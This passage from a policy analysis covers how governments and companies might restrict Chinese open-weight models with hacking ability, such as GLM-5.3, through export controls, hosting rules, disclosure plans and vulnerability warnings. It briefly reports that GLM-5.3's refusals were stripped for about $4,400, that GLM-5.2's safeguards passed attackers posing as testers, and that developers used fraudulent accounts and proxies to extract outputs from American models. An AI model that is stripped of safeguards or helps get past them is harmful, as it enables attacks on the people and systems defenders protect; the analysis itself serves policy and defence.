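Graylin and Rosenwasser also cite the growth of Chinese open-weight models on OpenRouter, from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to a majority in 2026. They wrote less than three weeks after the order, so nearly all of that growth must have come before it. Price is a more likely cause than the order. Reuters reported in July that GLM-5.2 cost roughly a sixth as much as comparable American models, according to Lingua Sinica, which covers Chinese media.

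It is still reasonable to expect some customers to switch. Experts quoted in Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) thought improvised decisions about access were making American AI harder to sell abroad, and French President Macron warned at the G7 summit that the ability to "turn off the switch" would hurt the American companies too. A bank that has lost access once has a good reason to keep a downloaded model as a backup. The announcements aren't enough to measure the order's effect, which would require comparing foreign customers' spending before June and after July and separating the effect of the order from that of the arrival of cheaper models.

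Such a switch would also work against the order's purpose. Commerce was worried that users could get around Fable's safeguards. A customer who switches to an open-weight model gets one whose safeguards anyone can remove, and no company can watch for misuse.

### The debate over listing Moonshot

Pressure to restrict Chinese developers grew after Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its weights on 27 July. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) reports that on 22 July the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable on an industrial scale and of using export-controlled Nvidia servers through Thailand. Moonshot denied copying other models.

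The dates make the claim about Fable doubtful. Fable was publicly available from 9 to 12 June and again from 1 July, so Moonshot had about 18 days of access before it launched Kimi K3. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, quoted in Just Security, thinks Fable "likely had no impact as a distillation teacher". The dates don't rule out distillation from older models, and they aren't evidence either way about the servers in Thailand.

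Officials considered several responses, including a ban on use in government systems and restrictions under the 1977 emergency law. Lawfare reported that by early September they were weighing Entity List designations, and that the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had said sanctions were "on the table".

Listing Moonshot would leave Kimi K3 just as easy to download, but it could make the next model harder to build, mainly by cutting off American servers and software that Moonshot can still buy lawfully. Sanctions could also stop Americans from paying Moonshot for its hosted service. If the government tried to block the files as well, it would face a court fight over informational materials. Some officials went further and proposed export controls on what American companies could get from abroad, an idea that Just Security calls "puzzling".

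Technology companies objected in an open letter. It had 179 signatories at first. OpenAI, Google and Amazon signed later, and by September there were over 230. In the version published by Microsoft (2026), the signatories warn against "premature restrictions on open models" that could reduce competition or push innovation overseas. They also ask officials not to confuse ordinary distillation with theft. Anthropic didn't sign. It opposed a blanket ban on open-weight models but wanted action against Chinese companies that distil American ones. Both positions fit the companies' commercial interests, since many of the signatories build on open models or sell computing power to run them, while Anthropic competes with those models.

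Just Security argues that a company with a complaint about copying should go to the US International Trade Commission, which can exclude infringing imports. That remedy would work poorly for model weights, because a federal appeals court held in *ClearCorrect v. International Trade Commission* (2015) that the commission's power covers physical articles, not files sent over the internet. Just Security also proposes admitting any model to the US market only after safety tests, which would address the danger directly and treat American and Chinese developers alike.

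### Chokepoints and the rule on rented chips

In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still work after developers publish a model's weights, but only at the right chokepoints, which are things a developer needs and only a few suppliers can provide. The FDD (2025), a Washington think tank that favours strict controls on China, lists chips, the networks that connect them, advanced memory and knowledge of how to build models as chokepoints. It claims that controlling these can delay China's most advanced models and make them more expensive.

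Graylin and Rosenwasser reply that three years of chip controls failed to open a lasting gap and probably sped up China's own chip industry. Their evidence is that the gap narrowed, which refutes promises of a permanent American lead, but it might have narrowed faster without the controls. A separate essay in Just Security argues more moderately that controls can gain time but can no longer determine who leads in AI.

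Z.ai says GLM-5.3 got better at hacking through training done after the base model was built, which usually needs far less computing power than building the base model. Chip controls strict enough to delay a new base model might therefore do little to stop a developer from making an existing one more dangerous.

The US tightened its chip export controls on 19 November 2026, when a rule on remote access, which means using chips in someone else's data centre, took effect. A supplier now needs a licence to export advanced chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to give companies from China or certain other countries more than a set amount of computing power. A data centre that already has the chips needs permission to start doing this. The rule also requires licences for most shipments of the chips to Thailand, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Brazil.

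The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An Nvidia H100 scores nearly 16,000, so the limit equals about 750 H100s, a figure that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) credits to TechCrunch. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the limit "notably low" because the Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice as much without a licence.

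A rough calculation shows what a Chinese developer could still do below the limit. Training GLM-5 took about 6.8 × 10²⁴ operations, on the estimate used earlier for the EU's threshold. In practice an H100 might perform about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, so 750 of them would need

6.8 × 10²⁴ / (750 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 2.3 × 10⁷ seconds,

or almost nine months. That is a serious delay when the leading open-weight model changes every month or two. Later training of the kind that produced GLM-5.3 could take much less time. The developer could also use Chinese chips, or rent from several data centres that don't share work, though splitting one training run between them would be difficult.

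The rule does nothing about people who already have a dangerous model. A single server with eight H200 chips has enough memory for GLM-5, and a criminal who rents one is far below the rule's limit, which is equivalent to more than 90 such servers.

BIS may also have lacked the power to make parts of the rule. WilmerHale notes that BIS used to advise that its rules did not cover providing computing power, and had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access. That bill has not become law. BIS now says its 2023 rules already prohibited some of these rental arrangements, which could expose companies to penalties for business they thought was legal. The agency still has a stronger legal case than it had with Anthropic, because physical chips cross borders and their buyers accept conditions on how they use them.

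In December 2026 it was too early to see any effect. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) says that data centres already above the limit have 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. BIS is taking comments until 19 January, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), and could still change the rule.

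China may soon have its own export control that applies at a more useful point, before a model's weights are released. On 16 October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed 40 additions, including AI models, to the list of technologies that it bans or restricts for export. Companies had to start registering exports of these technologies immediately, although the list was only a draft. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that registration applies when a company licenses Chinese technology abroad, but that it isn't clear what counts as exporting a model. Publishing weights under a licence open to anyone in the world might count. If it does, and the ministry keeps the proposal, Beijing could stop the release of a model like GLM-5.3.

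## Restrictions and disclosure duties for companies that host or use a model

As of November 2026, the US had no general rule on which open-weight models private companies could host or use, though officials and lawmakers had proposed several. Such rules could greatly affect the full version of GLM-5.3, because most users don't own the server it needs and have to go through a company. They would affect the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash much less, because it runs on a desktop computer.

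### What it takes to run each version

The standard version of GLM-5.3 stores each parameter in eight bits and fits on one server with eight high-end chips, such as Nvidia's H200. SGLang is a program for serving models, and its guide, *GLM-5.3*, recommends this version. A 16-bit version takes up about 1.5 terabytes and needs two such servers or one with newer chips.

Compressed copies need less memory. The table gives Unsloth AI's figures for *GLM-5.3* and *GLM-5.3-Flash*. Agreement is how often the compressed and original models rank the same next token as most likely.

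| Version | Memory needed | Example of a suitable machine | Agreement with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3, 4-bit | Up to 475 GB | Server with four H200 chips | 94% |
| GLM-5.3, 2-bit | 245 GB | Two Nvidia DGX Sparks or a 256 GB Mac Studio | 79% |
| Flash, 4-bit | Up to 210 GB | 256 GB Mac Studio | 92% |
| Flash, smallest 3-bit | 128 GB | One DGX Spark or a 128 GB Mac | 82% |

An agreement of 82% doesn't mean that the compressed model keeps 82% of its hacking ability. Some of the differences are harmless because several tokens are often equally good. But a small mistake can ruin an exploit, so the published hacking scores may not hold for such heavily compressed copies.

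Nvidia's DGX Spark, a small desktop computer for AI work, cost $3,999 when it went on sale in October 2025. Running the 2-bit version of GLM-5.3 requires two of them, which would cost about $8,000 at that price. A determined individual could afford that, but the model would be weakened and would probably run slowly.

Using an inference provider is far cheaper. If an H200 chip rents for $3 an hour, a server with eight of them costs $24 an hour. Featherless lists a price of $4.40 for output on its page for *GLM-5.3*, presumably per million tokens. A user who receives 60 tokens a second gets 216,000 in an hour, which would cost

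216,000 / 1,000,000 × $4.40 ≈ $0.95,

plus a charge for input. Leaving input aside, renting the server costs about 25 times as much. The provider can charge so little because it divides each server among many customers, while someone who rents a whole server pays mostly for capacity they don't use.

Flash users have much less reason to depend on a provider, because someone who already owns a suitable desktop machine pays only for electricity. Many people will still prefer a hosted version for convenience. Flash was already popular on OpenRouter under the name Ox Alpha before Z.ai revealed what the model was, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. But if providers started checking their customers, Flash users could run the model at home instead. Flash also built a working exploit for $20.40 in Anthropic's tests.

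### How much use passes through companies

No reliable figure shows how much of an open-weight model's use passes through companies. OpenRouter, where Chinese models took the top three places in October, counts only the requests it handles. Hubs count downloads but can't track how the models are then used. The House committees found that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on the leading hub over the preceding year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Meinhardt and colleagues put the share at 17.1% for the year to August 2025, though the two counts may have used different methods.

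The committees' inquiry into Airbnb, Anysphere and DoorDash shows in more detail how businesses use these models. The committees began it with letters to Airbnb and Anysphere on 29 April 2026 (Jones, 2026, *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*). They added DoorDash in July and published their findings on 20 November.

Airbnb told investigators that it runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on US-based servers, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day.

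DoorDash had downloaded or tested models from at least six Chinese developers. It had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 in computing and operating expenses, so its total spending on them could be as low as $125,000. Neither DoorDash nor Airbnb had paid a Chinese developer anything. The committees concluded that spending figures are a poor measure of how widely American companies use these models.

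The American company Anysphere built Composer 2, a model in its programming tool Cursor, on a base model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. This became public only after an independent developer recognised the base model. Some customers had thought they were using Anysphere's own model.

The US government has had a similar problem. Reuters reported in September that a government website was using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed federal regulations.

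All of this use passes through companies or agencies that US authorities could regulate. But the committees were investigating ordinary businesses and call the three companies "illustrative, not exhaustive", so their findings can't be used to estimate how many attackers use a hosted model instead of a private copy. Bot Mutiny read about the first 20 of the report's 50 pages and found no allegation that any of the companies had broken the law.

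### What a host can do

An inference provider can identify its customers, log and filter their requests, and refuse to serve a model. Developers of closed models already do some of this. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models that are best at exploiting security flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

Identity checks would stop some casual misuse, but people can evade them. The House Homeland Security Committee says federal investigations found that major Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts and proxy networks that hide where requests come from to collect answers from American models. If those developers could deceive the best-funded AI companies in the US, a capable criminal could probably deceive a small provider.

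A provider that keeps logs can search them after an attack to find the account used to prepare it. But many customers do not want providers to keep logs. A law firm that sends a model confidential documents, for example, has a good reason to choose a provider that deletes them immediately.

A provider filters requests by running a second program that checks the model's inputs and outputs. The filter still works when someone has removed the model's own refusals. The House report estimates that it cost $4,400 to cut GLM-5.3's refusal rate from about 95% to between 3% and 6%.

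Filters have trouble telling attackers from defenders because both ask a model to find flaws and write exploits. Strict safeguards can block defenders, as Hugging Face found after the July attack on its systems. A looser filter would let through attackers who describe their work as routine testing, as GLM-5.2's own safeguards did in CAISI's tests.

A company that rents out servers has fewer options than one that sells access to a model. The cloud company Vultr has a page for *GLM-5.3* where customers choose their hardware and get the code to set up a private copy. Spheron, which rents out chips, published a guide to doing the same. These companies can check who their customers are and close accounts, but they normally can't see the requests customers send to their rented servers. A rule requiring them to filter requests would force them to inspect customers' machines.

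Vultr was offering GLM-5.3 by 9 September, before CAISI and Anthropic published their findings. The listing is evidence that the model was easy to rent, but it does not show how carefully Vultr checked its customers or whether it later tightened its terms.

### Proposed rules for hosts

The Commerce Department, the National Security Agency and the White House have explored restrictions on Chinese models since 2025, according to The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*, which summarises reporting by Axios. One option is an executive order that would impose security requirements and liability on US companies that host these models. Commerce had drafted rules to protect American supply chains by the summer of 2025, but advisers who wanted lighter regulation blocked them. The release of Kimi K3 and staff changes at the White House later strengthened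 the supporters of restrictions.

| Proposal | What it would do | Reported status |
|---|---|---|
| Security rules and liability for hosts | Make US hosts of Chinese models meet security requirements and bear liability | Under consideration in September 2026 |
| Targeted bans | Prohibit particular models | White House preferred this to a blanket ban |
| Disclosure | Make US companies post their use of Chinese models on their websites | Under discussion in November 2026 |
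| House recommendations | Bar Chinese models from federal systems and sensitive infrastructure, among other things | Published 20 November 2026, not binding |

If hosts were liable for any damage customers did with the model, their safest choice would be to stop offering it, since no filter catches everything. If they could instead avoid liability by checking customers, keeping logs and filtering requests, they would have a reason to take those precautions. That could reduce misuse while letting programmers and security teams keep using the model.

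The proposal, like the Commerce Department's existing rules on foreign technology, would not cover an American open-weight model that was just as good at hacking.

The New York Times reported that the White House preferred to ban specific models for national security reasons, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. Such a ban could follow directly from a hazard finding like CAISI's on GLM-5.3, and hosts would know which model to remove. But it would be easy to evade with a renamed derivative, and authorities would need to update it whenever a developer released an equally capable model.

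Congress has enacted much narrower limits. Sharma (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that they all work through the government's own purchasing because a ban on downloads might not be lawful. She would let the government inspect both open and closed models and keep lists of products it won't buy.

### The disclosure plan

The Treasury and the White House science office have discussed making American companies tell the public when they use Chinese models, as Reuters reported in *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). Companies such as Airbnb would have to disclose this on their websites. Reuters' three sources described the plan as a way to discourage reliance on Chinese AI without imposing new restrictions that could anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the idea was gaining support or would become a formal rule.

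Airbnb told Reuters that its AI activity "runs overwhelmingly on U.S.-origin models" and that it uses only a few Chinese ones, through approved American providers. That can be true even if Qwen handles tens of thousands of conversations a day. Customers could not tell from a notice that only named Qwen whether Airbnb used it for a small experiment or a central service.

John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, welcomed the plan and said risks remain even when a company runs a Chinese model on its own infrastructure. There is some evidence for this in research cited by the House report, which found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics. If a model had such a flaw, a public list would help customers find out which products used that model.

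Disclosure would do almost nothing to stop attackers, because a criminal who uses GLM-5.3 won't disclose it. Airbnb's use of Qwen to answer guests doesn't help anyone break into a network. The plan might therefore reduce legitimate use of Chinese models without reducing their misuse.

### What the House committees recommended

The committees announced 12 recommendations with their findings in *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (House Select Committee on China, 2026). The recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). The committees also want the government to evaluate Chinese models systematically and to support American open-weight alternatives.

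Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that the committees would also stop organisations from spending federal cybersecurity grants on Chinese models. They would extend existing federal restrictions beyond DeepSeek, which a Department of Homeland Security order already bars from civilian agencies' systems. Bot Mutiny reports that the ban on federal use would include a narrow exceptions process.

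Two of the recommendations respond to the Composer 2 case: a standard for recording where a model came from, and an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models inside a product. If Anysphere had been required to supply such a list, its customers would have known about the Moonshot model from the start. These lists would also make it easier for federal contractors to obey a ban on using a model. But they depend on honest suppliers, and someone who makes a derivative model for crime would have no reason to provide one.

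The committees had promised a measured approach. In July, the House Homeland Security Committee acknowledged that companies choose Chinese models for their performance, cost and flexibility, and called for "appropriately tailored safeguards" in high-risk uses. Under its recommendations, Airbnb could probably keep using Qwen for customer support.

Many companies could probably comply with a restriction quickly. DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model built into a larger system could take up to six months, but said it could switch models almost immediately in most of its other uses. Finding a substitute may be harder. The highest-ranked American open-weight model came tenth in the most recent independent ranking that the committees reviewed, behind six Chinese models.

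The recommendations that Smalley and Yeni Şafak list would reduce the government's dependence on Chinese models, but none would require an inference provider to check its customers or filter their requests. Someone planning an attack could still rent GLM-5.3 from an American company.

### Who wants restrictions and who doesn't

Microsoft, Google and Amazon signed the technology companies' open letter against "premature restrictions" on open models. All three sell access to models through their cloud services, so they would have to carry out a hosting rule and would face the cost of new checks and the risk of lawsuits. Their objection that restrictions could weaken competition is still reasonable, since cheap open-weight models put pressure on the prices of closed ones.

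The New York Times also reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were privately lobbying to restrict Chinese open models, according to The Decoder. OpenAI had signed the letter. Both companies could lose customers to cheaper Chinese models, which is a good reason to be suspicious of how broad a restriction they ask for. But their commercial interest doesn't make the danger imaginary, because government institutes in the US and Japan reached similar conclusions about GLM-5.3's hacking ability.

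Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, expected the government to rely on vague guidance and public warnings instead of a ban. He said, as quoted by The Decoder, that this would create enough legal uncertainty for heavily regulated companies to give up Chinese models. But he warned against scaring the largest cloud companies away from serving these models, because "this will just drive startups to sketchier providers".

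Ball offers no measurements, but the argument is plausible. A start-up that loses access to GLM-5.3 on a major American cloud can find the same files elsewhere, perhaps with a host that keeps no logs and doesn't answer police requests. A rule that removed the model only from the most careful hosts could make misuse harder to detect. The Tornado Cash case partly supports this, since one willing firm was enough to keep transactions going after most others refused them.

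The argument is weaker against moderate rules. An honest start-up has little reason to leave a reliable host just because the host asks for a company registration number. The customers most likely to leave are those who can't pass the check. Some would find another provider, but the extra effort, worse service or higher price might deter others.

An unnamed source close to the government told Axios that the actual pressure was "slower and more durable" than a ban, and came from purchasing rules, threats of sanctions and public campaigns against companies that use Chinese models. This could make banks and hospitals abandon the models without any new law. Attackers would have little reason to stop using them, because they don't need to win federal contracts or protect a reputation.

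### Z.ai's delay and licence

While Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks, it had more control over the model than any government has had since. It could have cancelled the release or permanently limited the model to approved customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

According to IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI*, Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 real software projects, including 1,097 of medium to high severity. If these figures are roughly right, a delay could have helped the maintainers of those projects, but two weeks was short, since security researchers commonly give software makers 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it.

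Any safeguards that Z.ai added to the model in that time offered little lasting protection once the weights were public. A longer delay would have given defenders more time, but Z.ai would have lost customers while rivals such as Moonshot kept publishing.

Z.ai's other precaution is a licence condition. A company that sells access to GLM-5.3 must pass a Z.ai security review before any commercial use if it and its affiliates have had revenue above $10 billion over any 12 consecutive months. According to *GLM-5.3*, by the Italian technology company Noze, the condition covers businesses that let outsiders run or fine-tune the model with meaningful control over it. Certain end-user products are exempt, and Z.ai decides what the review involves.

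The condition would cover Amazon, Microsoft and Google, the hosts that already have security teams, know most of their business customers and can't easily ignore a court. Small inference providers and people who rent servers would not need a review. A company as large as Airbnb could probably use the model in its own customer support without a review, because it wouldn't be selling access to the model. The condition also wouldn't cover a criminal with a private copy, who would ignore it anyway.

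The licence therefore applies its only security check to the hosts least likely to need it. If Amazon found the review too intrusive and declined to offer GLM-5.3, customers would go to smaller hosts that nobody had reviewed. Ball warned of the same displacement, but with the government causing it rather than the developer.

The review could also create a legal problem for American companies. Z.ai is on the Entity List, so cloud companies might need a US export licence to send it unpublished technical details of their security systems.

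The condition may also have a commercial purpose. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement, which Sharma describes as part of a strategy of giving models away and earning money from the services around them. A review on Z.ai's terms would likewise give it bargaining power over the companies that could sell its model most widely.

Flash has no such condition because Z.ai published it under the MIT licence. Nvidia, whose revenue is far above $10 billion, lists *GLM-5.3-Flash* in its catalogue as ready for commercial use. Z.ai therefore kept the least legal control over Flash, which is also the version that is hardest to control through hosts.

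Beijing could eventually impose a stricter check on foreign hosts than Z.ai has. Under China's draft export rules, deploying a covered model overseas would count as exporting technology, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. GLM-5.3 is well below the draft's threshold of 2 trillion parameters, but a model could also be covered if it ranked among the world's top ten on measures such as performance or use. The draft excludes open-source technology that is already public, and would simplify procedures for other exports involving open-source AI, for example through automatic licences.

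## Public warnings, patching and the attacks that followed

A public warning can help people defend themselves even when an attacker already has a private copy of a dangerous model. If a bank fixes its software, GLM-5.3 becomes less useful for attacking that bank. Organisations seem to fix flaws faster when a warning names a particular flaw and sets a deadline. The warnings cyber agencies issued after the tests of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 were much more general, and nobody has published a measurement of their effect.

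### A warning about how models were made

On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. It accuses six Chinese companies, including Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek, of training their models on billions of tokens taken from American ones. It also says that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, which is hard to reconcile with Moonshot having had access to Fable for only about 18 days.

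The advisory came out 11 days after GLM-5.3's weights, but only AI companies can take the three immediate actions it recommends: detecting suspicious accounts, subtly altering the answers those accounts receive, and sharing intelligence with one another. A hospital worried about an attack with GLM-5.3 can't take any of them, and it makes no difference to the hospital whether Z.ai copied an American model.

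The advice could still help defenders indirectly. If Chinese developers rely on copying as heavily as the agencies claim, blocking it might delay the next dangerous open-weight model. But Z.ai attributes GLM-5.3's hacking ability to later training that included practice on cyber tasks, and a developer can continue that training without access to American models.

The Czech warning about DeepSeek in 2025 was also mainly about the developer, so an organisation could follow it fully and be just as exposed to an attacker using a DeepSeek model.

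### What cyber agencies told defenders

Several agencies had warned defenders about AI hacking before Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 came out. The Australian Signals Directorate did so in April 2026, soon after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. According to iTnews' *UK cyber security agency warns of AI-driven 'patch wave'*, the directorate said cheap open-weight models could reproduce many of Mythos Preview's discoveries, and that defenders could no longer safely assume attackers would be many months behind the best models.

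In May the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of software updates as AI uncovers old flaws. Computer Weekly's *UK's NCSC warns of ‘wave of patches’* reports that the NCSC advised organisations to start with systems exposed to the internet, turn on automatic updates and replace systems that can no longer be updated.

The cyber agencies of the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US) issued a joint call to action in June. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) takes this to mean that the agencies no longer think anyone can keep powerful hacking abilities from malicious users. New Zealand's NCSC also published guidance recommending that network defenders check that their existing security controls are still adequate.

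No cyber agency appears to have issued an alert to defenders specifically about Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3. Later British warnings covered AI in general. In November, NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) predicted AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years and blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving organisations exposed. On 1 December, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) urged all organisations to reassess their risk. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the agency was responding to news that two AI models had solved UK AISI's hardest simulated network.

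| Date in 2026 | Who gave the warning | What prompted it | Main advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Australian Signals Directorate | Mythos Preview and similar models | Patch promptly, expose fewer systems, use AI for defence |
| May | UK NCSC | Flaws found with AI | Prepare for many more updates |
| September | NSA, CISA and FBI | Copying of US models | AI companies should detect and disrupt copying |
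| October | South Korean financial regulators | Attacks on financial firms | Block the attacker's addresses, close unnecessary outside access |
| December | UK NCSC | Two models' test results | Expose fewer systems, patch within hours |

The advice to defenders became more urgent between April and December but otherwise barely changed. That makes sense, because a software update protects a company whichever model an attacker uses. A warning about a new model therefore gives defenders little new information, and a company that had ignored the advice in May would have learned in December mainly that it had less time to update its software.

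Authorities can also warn organisations individually. The NCSC's Early Warning service tells organisations about suspected break-ins. According to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*, the service notified 8,500 organisations in the year to August 2026. An organisation that gets such a message has much more reason to act than one that reads a blog post, but ITPro gives no figure for how many acted.

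### Evidence from CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws

CISA has published a catalogue of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities since November 2021. It adds a flaw only if there is evidence that attackers have used it and there is a clear remedy, such as an update. Civilian federal agencies must fix each listed flaw by a deadline, often two or three weeks away. CISA encourages private companies to do the same but can't make them.

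The security-ratings company Bitsight scans organisations' systems from the internet and records when a flaw disappears. In 2024 it reported that the median time to fix a flaw was 174 days if it was listed and 621 days if it was not. Federal agencies met CISA's deadlines more often than organisations that weren't bound by them.

The 447-day gap surely overstates the catalogue's effect. CISA lists flaws that attackers are already using, which also attract news coverage and urgent messages from software makers. Many companies would have fixed these flaws relatively quickly even without the catalogue.

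CISA's figures from 2023 show a much smaller difference. Federal agencies fixed listed flaws nine days faster on average than unlisted ones, and 36 days faster on internet-facing systems. These figures aren't directly comparable with Bitsight's, because they are averages for agencies that may already have been patching quickly. Like Bitsight's, they also don't separate the effect of listing a flaw from the effect of its danger.

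Comparing federal agencies with everyone else is more useful because both groups face the same listed flaws and can read the same public warnings. The agencies' better record suggests that a binding deadline helps beyond the warnings alone. But agencies also get help from CISA and must report their progress to it, which may explain some of the difference.

Even with a listing, most repairs are slow compared with the pace of AI development. With a median repair time of 174 days, more than half of the affected organisations would still have the flaw after four months, which is CAISI's estimate of how far GLM-5.3 was behind the leading US systems. In Anthropic's test, GLM-5.3-Flash built a working exploit from public information in only eight hours, so even a two-week federal deadline could be too long.

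A hazard finding is also harder to act on than a catalogue entry. CISA tells an organisation which program to update, while CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.3 shows that attackers have a better tool. Testers sometimes know of specific flaws. Kumari reports that Anthropic's researchers, working with GLM-5.3, found exploitable flaws in wireless and graphics drivers and in network device software. But publishing the details before a fix exists would also help attackers, so researchers normally tell the software's maker first and give it time to fix the flaws.

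### Project Glasswing's head start

Anthropic used this kind of private warning on a large scale before a comparable open-weight model existed. On 7 April 2026 it announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software. The project began with about 50 partners, mostly organisations whose software many others depend on. On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

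Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reports that the partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity in their own software within weeks. The update doesn't give the number they had fixed, but it describes one clear success at Mozilla, which found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing the model. An attacker who gets GLM-5.3 can't use those flaws against anyone who has installed that version.

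Anthropic separately used Mythos Preview to scan over 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers. The model flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, then checked 1,752 of the 6,202. They confirmed that 1,587 (91%) were real, but agreed with the model that they were high or critical in only 1,094 cases (62%).

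By the time of the update, Anthropic had told maintainers about an estimated 530 flaws of high or critical severity, and maintainers had fixed 75. Anthropic gave several reasons for the low number. Most of the customary 90 days for repairs had not yet passed. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic may have missed some repairs. Maintainers were also overloaded, and some asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

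The security writer Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier, 2026) that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing details. Anthropic had a good reason to withhold details of unpatched flaws, but its later figures support his complaint about patching.

The table compares the totals for open-source flaws of every severity on two dates. The May figures come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a message to a security mailing list (Coopersmith, 2026), and the November figures come from the dashboard itself (Anthropic, 2026).

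| Open-source flaws | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Projects with reported flaws | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share known to be patched | 6% | 12% |
| Not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share was low in November partly because maintainers had not had time to deal with new reports. But the 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May had all passed the 90-day mark by 20 August, eight days before GLM-5.3's weights came out. Even if all 629 patches were for those early flaws, 967 of them (61%) would still have had no known patch in November. Some of the 967 had probably been fixed quietly or were false alarms, since Anthropic sent many reports without checking them first, at the maintainers' request. Hundreds of real flaws still likely remained open.

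According to the update, a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average. That average presumably covers only patched flaws, which would explain why it seems to conflict with the backlog.

Anthropic's 1,596 reports in May also amounted to only 7% of the model's 23,019 findings. The security company VulnCheck later checked the published records and likewise put the share at under 10%. It found 18 flaws that had been patched before Anthropic reported them.

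Companies repaired their own code much faster than open-source projects did. In three weeks, customers used Claude Security, another Anthropic product, to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic's explanation is that open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers and a longer disclosure process. This is evidence that a shortage of people to make repairs can be a bigger obstacle than a lack of warning. Funding maintainers might therefore prevent more harm than issuing another public alert.

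The head start was also short. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights less than three months after that forecast and less than five months after Glasswing began. One model doesn't disprove a forecast about many companies, but Fasano and colleagues wrote in September that models with similar capabilities had "now arrived". On 6 October, Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into a broader programme with three levels of access, according to its main project page, *Project Glasswing* (2026).

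A patch also protects only the people who install it. Publishing one can put everyone else at greater risk, because attackers can study the change to find the flaw it fixes. The figures for Glasswing count patches that software makers have written, so they don't measure how many users were protected when GLM-5.3 arrived.

### What is known about the South Korean attacks

In late September and October 2026, intruders stole personal data from South Korean financial firms. Shinhan Bank's breach came to light first, on 30 September, and six other firms reported breaches within days. By 14 October the count had reached 16 firms and about 100,000 personal records, according to The Korea Times' *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records* (2026). The data included names, contact details and resident registration numbers, but regulators had found no evidence that account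 or card numbers were stolen.

Investigators suspected a single attacker using AI mainly because the same internet address had appeared at all of the first seven firms and because they had found traces of Artex, according to The Straits Times' *South Korean banks on high alert after wave of cyberattacks*. Artex is an open-source Chinese program that uses AI to test systems for weaknesses, and companies can use such tools to check their own defences. The Korea Times' *AI-powered attacks on banks expose technological lag in Korea's financial cyber defenses* (2026) reports that the traces were on a server investigators believed the attacker had used, and notes that the use of a Chinese tool doesn't mean the attack came from China.

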